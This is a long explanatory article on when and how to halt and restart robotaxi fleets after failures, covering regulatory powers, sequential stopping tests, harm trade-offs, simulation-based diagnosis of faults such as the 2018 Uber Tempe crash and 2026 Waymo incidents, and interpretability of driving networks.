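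Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the decision to stop a vehicle from the search for a cause. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if it no longer meets the requirements. Special inspectors investigate incidents to understand and reduce the risks, without assigning blame. The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, the conduct that did so much damage in the Cruise case. The full system was not yet in force in 2026.

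The main powers differ in what they demand before cars can return:

| Who acts | What they can stop | What must happen before a return | Is a cause required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Any part of its own fleet | It meets its own conditions | Only if it chooses, as Waymo did in May 2026 |
| California DMV | Driverless driving in all or part of the state | The company shows effective corrective action | Not as a stated condition of the freeway order |
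| California emergency officials | Driving in a temporary emergency area | The incident ends | No |
| NHTSA | It can require a recall, but has no robotaxi permit to suspend | The manufacturer supplies a remedy, often while the cars keep running | The form has a field for it, which Waymo left blank |
| European approval authorities | Use of the approved vehicle type | The manufacturer corrects the safety problem | Monitoring calls for analysis of failures, but corrected behavior is the main test |
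| British government | Use of an authorised vehicle | The vehicle meets the requirements again | Inspectors look for causes separately |

A regulator that requires only corrected behavior can still ask for the cause of a failure when it doubts the evidence. California has good reason to ask Waymo, because the company's June update to correct the freeway problem did not prevent the October and November incidents. Knowing why would help the DMV decide which closures to test. Otherwise, the agency has to choose them by outward features, such as cone spacing or sign position, which may not be the ones that affect the software's behavior.

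## How many failures justify a halt and how wide it should be

An operator or regulator has to decide whether to halt a fleet before anyone knows how dangerous the fault is. Halting a safe fleet sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often, but keeping an unsafe one running to collect more evidence puts people on public roads at risk.

### One failure and several thousand cars

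Cars running the same software have the same software faults, so if one drives past a ramp-closure sign, the others probably would too.

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million freeway miles a week (an invented figure), and a fault sends a car into a closed lane once every million miles. If the 3,871 cars in Waymo's June recall shared that driving equally, each car would go about 74 years between failures and its record would look excellent, but the fleet would have a failure every week.

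This reasoning applies only to what the cars have in common. A misaligned camera on one car is no reason to stop the others, and a wrong map endangers only the cars that use it.

Shared software also makes failures happen in groups. Of the 13 spring incidents in Waymo's report to NHTSA, five happened on one day and seven on another. If seven cars approach the same closure, they will probably all make the same mistake, so as evidence of how often the software misreads closures, seven incidents are hardly better than one. But each car could hit a worker. A tester should therefore count closures to judge how common the fault is, and cars to judge how much danger it creates. Waymo's report doesn't give the number of separate closures the seven cars entered.

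### Weighing failures as they arrive

An ordinary significance test fixes the amount of data in advance, so it doesn't suit someone who checks a fleet's record every morning. Each check makes it more likely that an alarming result will appear by chance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a misuse with the opposite effect, in which a tester extends a test that a car has failed, giving it another opportunity to pass by luck.

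A sequential test allows for repeated checks. The best-known version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares a failure rate the operator would accept with one it wouldn't. If these are a and b failures a week, and the fleet has had k failures in t weeks, the record is (b/a)^k × e^(−(b − a)t) times as likely under the unacceptable rate as under the acceptable one. The tester raises an alarm when this ratio passes a chosen threshold.

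Suppose an operator would accept one closed-lane entry every two weeks but not two a week. Each entry multiplies the ratio by 4, and each quiet week multiplies it by about 0.22. With a threshold of 20, a fleet at the accepted rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever causing an alarm. In general, the threshold is 1 divided by the false-alarm probability the tester will tolerate (*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, 2026). The limit on false alarms holds however often the tester looks and whenever she stops. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls this property much stronger than what classical tests require.

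Three entries in the first five days of monitoring would raise the alarm, as would four in the first 11 days or five in the first 18. Two entries alone never would, because they can't bring the ratio above 16.

To cut the false-alarm limit to 1 in 100, the operator has to raise the threshold to 100. Three entries then never trigger an alarm, and four do so only if they happen within four days. If the fleet really has two entries a week, the average wait for an alarm rises from about 19 days to about 28, and the cars enter two or three more closed lanes in the extra nine days or so. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats this as a trade-off between "consumer risk", the chance of accepting a bad fleet, and "producer risk", the chance of rejecting a good one. Road workers have a reason to prefer the lower threshold, but an operator that loses money with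 every false alarm may prefer the higher one.

The choice of the two rates can matter more than the threshold. If the operator also considered one entry a week unacceptable, the average wait at that rate would be about 17 weeks, because that rate is so close to the accepted one. Betschinske and colleagues note that the required driving becomes impossibly long as the two rates get closer. They also criticise an earlier proposal for choosing the second rate arbitrarily, and for using a test that doesn't limit the chance of passing for every system that is worse than acceptable.

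The same formula covers failures so serious that one is enough to justify a halt. Suppose the operator would accept a car dragging a pedestrian once in 200 weeks, but not once in four weeks. One such event multiplies the ratio by 50, which is enough to raise the alarm if it happens within the first three weeks. The number of failures needed for a halt therefore depends on how often the operator would accept that kind of failure.

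Long quiet periods can make the test slow to react. After four weeks without an entry, the ratio in the closed-lane example has fallen to about 0.0025. If a software update then introduces a fault, the alarm won't go off until the seventh entry, even if the entries come in quick succession. The operator can restart the count with each release, but each new count has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40 percent.

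Another solution is to give the new software to only part of the fleet and compare the two groups. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) describes a method for continuously comparing two streams of events whose rates change over time. A large streaming company used the method to monitor experiments on its customers and detected an increase in calls to its help line. The method could in principle compare two groups of robotaxis, if both groups passed similar closures.

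These formulas assume that failures happen independently, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) observes that researchers use such models for mathematical convenience. If all seven entries on May 18 happened at one closure, counting them separately would multiply the ratio by more than 16,000, enough to require an immediate halt. Counting the closure once would multiply it by 4, far too little to raise an alarm.

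A tester also has to adjust the count for how much the cars drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of automated-vehicle incidents stayed almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate per million miles seemed to fall, though chance could easily explain the drop. A rule such as "halt after three failures a month" would become stricter every time the operator bought more cars. For closed lanes, the best denominator is the number of closures the cars passed, because driving a million miles on open freeway doesn't test for this fault.

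### Whether earlier evidence should delay a halt

A car that has done well in simulation might deserve more patience after its first failures on the road. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, show how a tester could treat simulation results as a certain amount of road driving, then add the events and miles from actual road driving.

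Suppose simulation predicts that the fleet will enter a closed lane once every 2 million miles, and the fleet then does so three times in its first million miles. If the tester gives the simulation as much weight as 4 million miles of road driving, its prediction counts as two entries in 4 million miles. Adding the road data gives five entries in 5 million miles, or one per million. If she gives the simulation only as much weight as 400,000 miles, the estimate is about 2.3 per million.

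The tester has to choose this weight herself, and the three failures should affect her choice. They happened six times as often as the simulator predicted, so they are evidence against the simulator as well as the car. An operator that keeps giving its simulator the same weight after such failures will be slow to halt when the simulator is wrong.

Morton and colleagues also calculated when a manufacturer should continue testing despite a bad record. In their model, the manufacturer receives a reward for demonstrating that its system is safe and a penalty for each hazardous event. In their example, with no outside evidence and no expected improvement, continuing was never worthwhile once the observed rate of hazardous events exceeded the safety standard. Continuing made more sense if the manufacturer had tested very little, had many quarters left for testing, or expected its engineers to improve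 the system. Strong prior evidence of safety, patience, and a large reward for success also favored continuing.

This model describes the manufacturer's interests well, but that makes it a weaker guide to public policy. The company gets the reward for finishing the tests, while people outside the car bear some of the risk. A regulator could increase the penalty in the same model and reach a different answer.

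### Freeways only or the whole fleet

Waymo's two pauses in May 2026 differed in scope. It stopped all service in four cities because of extreme weather and, a day later, stopped only freeway driving in four other areas because of construction zones (SFist, 2026). A storm can flood any road in a city, while the known construction-zone failures had happened on freeways.

An invented example shows when the narrower choice is better. A fleet drives 9 million miles a week on streets and 1 million on freeways. A unit of harm could be one injury, with worse injuries counting for more. On streets, the fleet causes 0.2 units per million miles, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. On freeways, a fault makes the fleet cause 1.5 units per million miles, compared with 0.5 for human drivers. Human drivers take over any miles the fleet gives up.

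If the fleet keeps running, the weekly harm is 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.5, or 3.3. A freeway restriction replaces the 1.5 with 0.5 and reduces the total to 2.3. A full halt raises it to 9.5, because human drivers also cover the 9 million street miles.

But the cause of the freeway fault may also affect street driving. Suppose it would raise the fleet's street harm to 5 units per million miles.

| Choice | Weekly harm if the fault affects only freeways | Weekly harm if it also affects streets |
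|---|---|---|
| Keep the fleet running | 3.3 | 46.5 |
| Restrict it from freeways | 2.3 | 45.5 |
| Halt the whole fleet | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If p is the probability that the fault also affects streets, the expected harm under a freeway restriction is 2.3 + 43.2p units a week. This exceeds the 9.5 units from a full halt when p is above about 17 percent. A full halt can therefore be the better choice even when the streets are probably safe, because wrongly leaving the cars there adds 36 units of harm a week, while wrongly removing them adds only 7.2.

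Finding the cause makes the choice much easier. At a p of 20 percent, an operator who doesn't know the cause does best with a full halt, which results in 9.5 units of harm a week. If investigators could tell the two cases apart, the operator would restrict the cars four times out of five and halt them otherwise, and the harm would average about 3.7 units a week. If the software can't recognise a particular ramp sign, for example, p would be very low, because streets have no ramps. It would be higher if the cars recognise closures but give them too little weight against other hazards, which Waymo listed as a possible explanation in June.

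The fleet's street driving is also evidence about p. If the fault affected streets and each unit of harm were a separate injury, the fleet would injure about six people there a day, so one day without an injury would almost rule out the fault on streets. If the harm came instead from rare deaths, each counted as 100 units, a week without a death would lower p only from 17 to about 12 percent. The argument for a full halt is therefore strongest when a fault could kill, is new, or appears only in conditions that the cars haven't met since the last update.

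### Road workers, displaced trips and near misses

The calculation lets harm prevented for one person offset harm done to another. Suppose a repaired fleet caused 0.4 units of harm per million freeway miles, all of it to road workers, while human drivers caused 0.5, with only 0.1 falling on workers. By this calculation the fleet should drive because it does less harm in total, but the workers would face four times the risk they face from human drivers. They gain little from the rides and can't choose which cars pass them.

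A regulator could set a separate limit for harm to workers, so that safer travel for passengers couldn't offset that harm. The limit would have to account for human drivers, who also enter construction zones and hit people. California's reasoning came closer to a separate limit than to weighing total harm, since the reasons CBS News quotes are about danger in zones where workers are present, and none are about harm that Waymo may prevent elsewhere.

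The result also depends on the assumption that human drivers take over every mile. If they took over only half, and the other half went to trains or were not driven at all, a full halt would cause 4.75 units of harm and would be better than a restriction when p exceeded about 6 percent, instead of 17 percent.

Under a freeway restriction, robotaxis can still make trips on surface streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change Waymo's routes, the length of its rides and its cost compared with Lyft or Uber. If the cars drove 1.2 million extra street miles to replace the million on freeways, those miles would cause 0.24 units of harm, about half of what human drivers would cause on the freeway. A restriction would be even safer than the table suggests, provided the problem doesn't also affect driving on surface streets.

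The hardest number to estimate is the risk of harm from an event in which nobody was hurt. Waymo reported no collisions in its autumn closed-lane entries, so they would add nothing to a count of injuries. If Waymo's cars drove 1 million freeway miles a week (again an invented figure), the 11 entries in 40 days would be about 1.9 per million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles, or 0.21 per million. The closed-lane entries alone would match that rate only if about one in nine ended in a serious injury.

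That seems high, even for a car driving at speed past workers. But Waymo's human benchmark comes mostly from city streets, and crashes are less frequent per mile on freeways. If the cars drove only 100,000 freeway miles a week, one entry in 90 would be enough. On these rough figures, the case for California's restriction is uncertain if the aim is to reduce total injuries, but stronger if the aim is to protect the workers in the closed lanes.

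Broader counts of near misses are hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including driving into oncoming traffic and coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo has pointed to its low rate of serious crashes, which is compatible with CNN's findings. The CNN count, as reported, doesn't include how often human drivers do the same things over the same distance, and we can't tell from a low crash rate how many of the near misses could have killed someone.

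Engineers can estimate a crash rate from near misses with extreme value analysis. They measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend it to the point of contact. According to Betschinske and colleagues, earlier researchers obtained collision estimates that matched traffic statistics, with far less driving than an ordinary test would need. But the estimates depended heavily on how they measured closeness. In a closed lane, for example, time to collision with the nearest worker would not reflect the danger if the crew were on a break.

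### Proving a repair while the cars are parked

Halting a fleet and restarting it can involve opposite burdens of proof. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes two possible tests. One assumes the system is unsafe until the data show it meets the standard, and the other assumes it is safe until the data show it doesn't. When harmful events are very rare, a safe system can have an alarming record by chance, so there may be too little data to show whether the system meets the standard. In that case, a running fleet will keep running and a halted one will stay parked, even if the evidence about both is the same.

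Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, or about once every 3.6 days. If the incidents were independent and the repair had changed nothing, the chance of 11 days without one would be less than 5 percent. Eleven such days would therefore be statistically significant evidence of improvement, provided the cars drove as much and passed as many closures per day as before.

The incidents probably weren't independent, since three happened on one day. If the 11 entries came from five closures, the test would need to last 24 days rather than 11. Passing it would also show only that the repair had helped. A repair that halved the rate of entries would have a 22 percent chance of passing the 11-day test. To show that the rate had fallen by at least 90 percent, the cars would have to drive for 109 days without an entry.

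A quiet period after a repair can prove little, as Waymo's June repair shows. Rides returned to the freeways on July 29, and Waymo's autumn count starts on October 1. If there were no entries in between, the cars went nine weeks without one before the failures resumed. At the spring rate, nine days without an entry would have been significant. Fewer miles or fewer closures in late summer could explain the quiet period.

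The operator can't gather even this kind of evidence while the cars are off the freeway, because they have no chance to enter a closed lane there. Simulation, a closed track and drives with a specialist at the wheel can each replace a different part of the missing experience.

Simulation is the easiest way to repeat the known failures. Betschinske and colleagues say that when developers change only software, they can replay recorded sensor data instead of running a new road test, if they have validated the replay. A new camera or a different mounting position would require more driving. They found no alternative that could fully replace road testing, partly because simulated sensors, surroundings and vehicles still aren't accurate enough.

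Good simulation results could still shorten the road test. In calculations by Morton and colleagues, evidence that the failure rate was half the permitted rate reduced the amount of driving needed. Evidence that it was 90 percent of the permitted rate could increase the driving needed, unless the tester trusted the evidence strongly. A simulation that predicts a marginal pass is therefore a reason for more road testing, though an operator in a hurry might treat it as permission to return to the road.

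A closed track provides real cones, signs and sensors, with dummies in place of workers. Ten cars could make 3,000 ten-minute runs there in 50 hours, but the main problem is that engineers choose the layouts. If they don't know what caused the cars to drive between the cones in May, they may build thousands of closures that leave out that cause.

California's order still allows driving with specialists, which exposes the cars to lane closures that the developer didn't design. A specialist has to take over before the car reaches the workers, so engineers need a simulation to judge whether the car would have entered the closed lane. This testing also covers far fewer miles. A hundred test cars, each driving 200 freeway miles a day, would take about 78 days to cover what a fleet driving 1 million miles a week covers in 11 days.

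The operator could shorten the 78 days by sending the test cars where road agencies have scheduled closures. If the cars met closures ten times as often per mile, they would need about eight days. Betschinske and colleagues discuss choosing routes for their difficulty but found no published attempt to calculate how much driving this saves. Scheduled closures also differ from improvised ones, such as the traffic break on Interstate 280, which no test driver could have planned to meet.

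The operator won't be certain that the repair works when the driverless cars return. If the repair has failed completely, 11 days of normal driving would produce about three entries into closures on average. Returning with a small fleet doesn't reduce the miles needed to show that the repair works, but it gives the operator time to stop after the first entry, before six more cars reach the same closure.

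### Triggers in published rules

Waymo's June recall report describes what its committees decided but doesn't say how many incidents require them to act. California's DMV likewise called "recurring incursions" an imminent hazard without saying how many incursions were enough.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers from driving systems that misjudge a situation without breaking down. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it requires the developer to define an acceptable level of risk before release and to monitor the cars afterwards, which can include checking the earlier estimate of the remaining risk. An operator could turn this into a stopping rule by publishing its estimated failure rate and halting the fleet when a sequential test shows that the real rate is higher.

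The standard offers several ways to define acceptable risk, which could lead to different decisions about the same fault. Under a "positive risk balance", an operator compares the harm its cars cause with the harm they prevent, so a fleet with a known closed-lane fault might keep using freeways. Another principle is to make risk as low as reasonably possible. This would support keeping the cars off freeways even if the fleet were safer than human drivers overall, because the restriction is feasible and leaves most of the service running.

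Aviation authorities have a more developed procedure. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responds to a possible defect in airliners. Staff first make a quick judgment without detailed calculations. If the danger is urgent, the agency acts at once and completes the analysis later. Otherwise, it calculates the risk from the age and use of the fleet, the pattern of failures and the outcomes of past failures. It then decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the unsafe condition.

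An operator could apply this sequence to the scope of a halt. If the first reports leave a substantial chance that a deadly fault affects street driving, it would stop the whole fleet and return the cars to the streets once engineers had ruled out such a fault. Starting with a narrow restriction and widening it after more incidents would let some rides continue, but it would expose the public to the possible fault when engineers know least about it.

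The National Academies also recommend accounting for the uncertainty in a risk estimate. If the whole uncertainty range is above the guideline, the agency can reject the risk with reasonable confidence, but if the range includes values on both sides of the guideline, the evidence is too weak for a clear decision. After a handful of incidents, the evidence on most robotaxi faults would probably still be too weak, so an operator should decide in advance how it will respond in such cases.

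The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* says that when nobody notices a failure immediately, its probability is hard to estimate accurately, so assessors should estimate it conservatively. The same applies when a robotaxi enters a closure without ever recognising it. An operator that counts only the entries its software flags will underestimate the failure rate, and any trigger based on that count will come too late.

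An operator would need to change the FAA's calculation before using it for driving software. Aircraft parts wear out, so a fleet's age helps predict its failures. Driving software doesn't wear out, but a new release can change its failure rate overnight, and years of data about earlier versions may then predict the next week's failures poorly.

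## Finding the cause from recordings and repeated simulation

Engineers can often find out why a car failed without looking inside its neural networks. They rerun the failure in simulation, changing one thing at a time to see whether the car still fails. The results can also show which other roads the fault affects, and so how much of the service an operator needs to stop.

### A closed lane, changed piece by piece

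In an invented example, a driverless car travels along a freeway at night at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour). Cones 30 metres apart close the lane to its right, and a flashing arrow sign stands where the closure begins. A truck in the lane to the left drifts towards the car. The car steers right, passes between two cones and continues in the closed lane.

The engineer first saves everything the car recorded, including the raw sensor data, the map, the messages its programs exchanged, and the steering and brake commands. She also saves the exact software version and its settings, because the operator may replace that version across the fleet within weeks. If she had only a newer version to rerun and the simulated car stayed out of the closed lane, she couldn't tell whether the newer version had fixed the fault or the rerun had failed to reproduce it.

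She then runs the old software on the recording, and the simulated car steers into the closed lane every time. If a change keeps the car out of that lane, the recorded images and traffic no longer match its position, so she rebuilds the scene as a closed-loop simulation. Before changing anything, she checks that the car still enters the closed lane in the rebuilt scene. Otherwise, she might mistake a flaw in the scene for a repair.

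This car has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, and perception labels each lane open or closed. The engineer can replace one program's output with the correct answer and see whether the rest of the system drives properly. She can also change the scene. She runs each version 20 times.

| Change | Label on the right lane | Runs that enter it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open | 20 |
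| Planner receives the correct lane label | Closed | 0 |
| Planner receives the truck's exact position and speed | Open | 20 |
| No truck | Open | 0 |
| Daylight | Open | 20 |
| No arrow sign | Open | 20 |
| Cones 15 metres apart | Closed | 0 |
| No truck, but the car's route takes an exit on the right | Open | 20 |

With the correct label, the planner keeps the car out of the closed lane even as the truck approaches, so the planner didn't cause this failure. An error in measuring the truck didn't cause it either, because using the exact measurements doesn't change the outcome.

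Removing the truck also prevents the failure, but the lane label is still wrong when the truck is gone. The truck only gave the car a reason to move right. When the engineer gives it a different reason, an exit on that side, the car enters the closed lane again. Someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that the car overreacts to trucks.

The result with closer cones is harder to interpret, because a car at this speed might not fit between cones 15 metres apart, which could have kept it out whatever the label. But the label also changed to "closed", which suggests that perception fails to recognise a closure when the cones are far apart.

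Supplying the correct label would also help separate the two explanations that Waymo gave NHTSA for its own closed-lane failures in spring 2026. If the cars stayed out of the closed lane once the planner had the right label, the fault would be in recognising the construction zone. If they still entered every time, the software would be giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the number of runs in which they entered fell from 20 to 8, both faults would have contributed.

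### From one failure to a set of tests

The recorded scene contains many details unrelated to the failure, so the engineer reduces it to the smallest version that still fails. If there are 16 other vehicles, she removes eight at once. If the car still enters the closed lane, she leaves those eight out and removes half of the rest. If only one vehicle matters, she can find it in four such steps. If the failure depends on two vehicles together, removing either one ends it, and she has to put some back and try removing smaller groups.

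She ends up with a straight road, widely spaced cones and a reason for the car to move right. She has to leave enough cones for a person to recognise the closure, or the lane really will look open.

Next she tests similar scenes to learn how far the fault extends. She tries seven cone spacings from 10 to 40 metres at four speeds, by day and by night, which makes 56 scenes. Running each scene 20 times makes 1,120 runs. Suppose the label is wrong whenever the cones are at least 25 metres apart and correct at 20 metres or less. Keeping the cars off freeways should then contain this fault, but only if road crews on city streets always place cones less than 20 metres apart. A few runs past real cones on a test track would show whether the limit of about 25 metres comes from the driving software or from the simulator.

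The engineer adds the original scene, the reduced scene and the nearby ones to the tests that every later release must pass. In these tests, the car has to label the lane correctly as well as stay out of it when it's closed, since it may stay out only because nothing prompts it to move right. She includes open lanes with a stray cone on the shoulder, because otherwise a repair that labelled every lane near a cone "closed" would pass. She also withholds some scenes from the colleagues who write the repair, so that they can't tailor it to the tests.

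### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest public account of how a car driven by an automated system came to kill someone.

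Investigators identified the exact software version the car was running, which was also on Uber's other Volvos. Uber played back the car's sensor data for them. The investigators compared Uber's recordings of the car's motion with those from Volvo's recorders and found them consistent. This was a useful check because Uber had supplied most of the evidence.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

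| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
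| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the poor predictions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The sensors had tracked the woman across the road, but the software never used that movement to predict that she would keep crossing.

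Uber's designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although this was a known hazard. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator received no warning when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car couldn't avoid the woman within the software's braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

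The wrong prediction was a more important technical fault than the delay, according to a rough calculation from the published speeds and limits. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Even if the software had skipped the delay and braked as hard as these limits allowed, the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles an hour. The car was nearly 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres if the software had predicted her path correctly at that point.

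Uber later ran the crash data through software from September 2018. Uber said this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to avoid her. The recognition result is more reliable than the braking result, because the car was still following its recorded path when it recognised her. The new version kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for people crossing mid-block and no longer delayed braking, so the rerun can't show which change prevented the crash.

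Volvo ran its own simulation to see whether the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have helped. That system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a steady pace, so the real system might have done worse.

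### Causes outside the software

The operator told investigators she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. The tablet's log showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video showed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact.

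The NTSB also identified contributing factors that rerunning the driving software would not have revealed. It blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and a failure to address operators' tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the driving. Uber had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

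Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, using a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and driving no faster than 25 miles an hour. Each car now carried two operators, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had also created a separate safety department. It was still testing only on that loop when the NTSB adopted its report eleven months later. Such a cautious return disrupted Uber less than it would disrupt a taxi operator, because Uber's test cars had not been carrying passengers.

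### An officer hidden by traffic

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic, moved off when passing traffic hid the officer, and collided with another vehicle. According to AutoSpies' summary of recall filing 26E087, the junction had appeared clear and the other vehicle came out from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that is probably about the same collision, although the exact day is blacked out. According to that report, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m., the car was moving at 8 miles an hour, and no injuries were reported. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

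AutoSpies infers that the car lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. The same sequence could also occur if the software kept the instruction but treated it as finished once the cross traffic had passed. An engineer could test this by keeping the officer visible, with a hand still raised, while the traffic clears. If the car moves off anyway, losing sight of the officer can't be the whole cause. If it waits, she can hide the officer again and give the planner an instruction to stay stopped.

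She could also remove the large obstruction. The car might then detect the other vehicle and stop in time, but it would still have disobeyed the officer.

Engineers should also test a repair for the opposite error. If the software keeps obeying every "stop" instruction until it detects a new one, the car may block the junction after the officer has left. The tests should include officers who walk away, wave the car on or hand over to a colleague.

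Waymo's cars had also stopped for school buses and then moved off too soon. Waymo traced this to a rule against holding up buses. The two failures look alike to a bystander, but fixing one might not fix the other.

### Failures that resist this method

Several different changes can each prevent the same failure. In the Tempe crash, an attentive operator, a correct path prediction or Volvo's emergency braking would probably have been enough. Simulation can show that each would have made a difference, but someone still has to decide which to repair. Repairing several is safest, since any one of them may fail next time.

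In the reverse case, a car has two faults, and either one is enough to cause the failure. Correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so an engineer who tests changes one at a time may dismiss both faults. She also has to test the changes in pairs, and 20 possible changes make 190 pairs.

Some failures don't reproduce reliably because small differences in sensor noise, or in the order in which programs finish their calculations, can change what the car does. If a failure appears in one rerun out of 50, an engineer whose change had no effect still has about a 67 percent chance of seeing 20 runs without the failure. She would need about 150 clean runs to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that her change had no effect. If the failure never reappears, she can't test a repair. Even good recordings can leave gaps. In Tempe, a slight communication delay left investigators unsure whether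 the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

An end-to-end network may have no lane label to correct. The engineer can still move the cones or remove the truck, and in some scenes the car's behavior is enough to tell the possible explanations apart. For example, if the car enters a closed lane when there is nothing to avoid, excessive caution about other hazards can't explain it. But if moving the cones closer together keeps the car out, she has no label to check whether it stayed out because the network recognised the closure or because the gap was too narrow.

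In systems like Waymo's, components exchange learned codes as well as lists of objects. If the engineer corrects the list but not the codes, the planner receives contradictory information. The car may then fail because of the contradiction, or keep failing because the planner relies on the uncorrected codes. She has to look inside the network to find out what the codes represent.

### Automating the diagnosis

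A computer can easily run every simulation in the closed-lane table, but choosing which ones to try and interpreting the results are harder to automate.

One older approach needs only the scene and the car's behavior. An engineer writes a rule, such as "never enter a closed lane", and a program searches for scenes in which the car breaks it. Do and colleagues trace this work through the search tools Breach and S-TaLiRo to Scenic, a probabilistic language for describing driving scenes. Such tools could find the range of scenes in which the closed-lane fault occurs. But people have to write the rules and choose what may vary, which becomes difficult as the number of road users and conditions grows. The search won't show that cone spacing matters, for example, unless someone chooses to vary it.

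SPHINX, a system by Do and colleagues, writes a diagnosis before it creates new scenes. It draws some of its evidence from inside the driving network. Other evidence, such as unsteady steering and the positions of nearby vehicles, is available from an ordinary recording. A tool limited to recordings could report that a car braked late or wavered between two paths, but it would have less evidence to explain why.

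Driving networks became more robust after retraining on SPHINX's scenes, according to Do and colleagues. This is only indirect evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because training on other difficult scenes might also have helped. A more direct test would be to plant a known fault in working software and count how often the tool identifies it. For example, the software could be made to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changes, as Uber's did. Until a tool has passed such tests, engineers should treat its diagnosis as a suggestion for a change to try in simulation.

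## Whether looking inside the driving network reveals the cause

After a car with an end-to-end network enters a closed lane, an engineer may have no lane label to check. The network has only layers of numbers between the camera image and the steering, and one number may respond to several unrelated things, such as a parked van, a wet road and a left turn. Interpretability researchers try to determine what these numbers represent and which ones cause the car's behavior. Some newer driving models also generate written reasons for their actions, which would save an investigator a lot of work if the reasons were accurate.

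### Splitting a layer into features

Researchers borrowed their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, from work on language models. It is a second network trained to represent the activity of one layer of the driving network as a short list of active features. Training it does not change the driving network.

The layer's activity at one moment is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, z. Each feature has a fixed pattern, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activity by adding up the patterns in proportion to their strengths, which gives Dz, where D is the table of patterns. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² over many recorded scenes, while allowing only the k strongest features to be active at once.

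An invented example shows why the limit matters. A layer has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features: "car ahead" with the pattern (1, 0), "cones" with (0, 1), and "red light" with (0.6, 0.8). When the layer's activity is (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as 1.2 units of "car ahead" plus 1.6 of "cones", or as 2 units of "red light". If k is 1, it must use "red light". That is reasonable if only a few things matter at any moment. But if the street contained a car and cones, the engineer would wrongly conclude that there was a red light.

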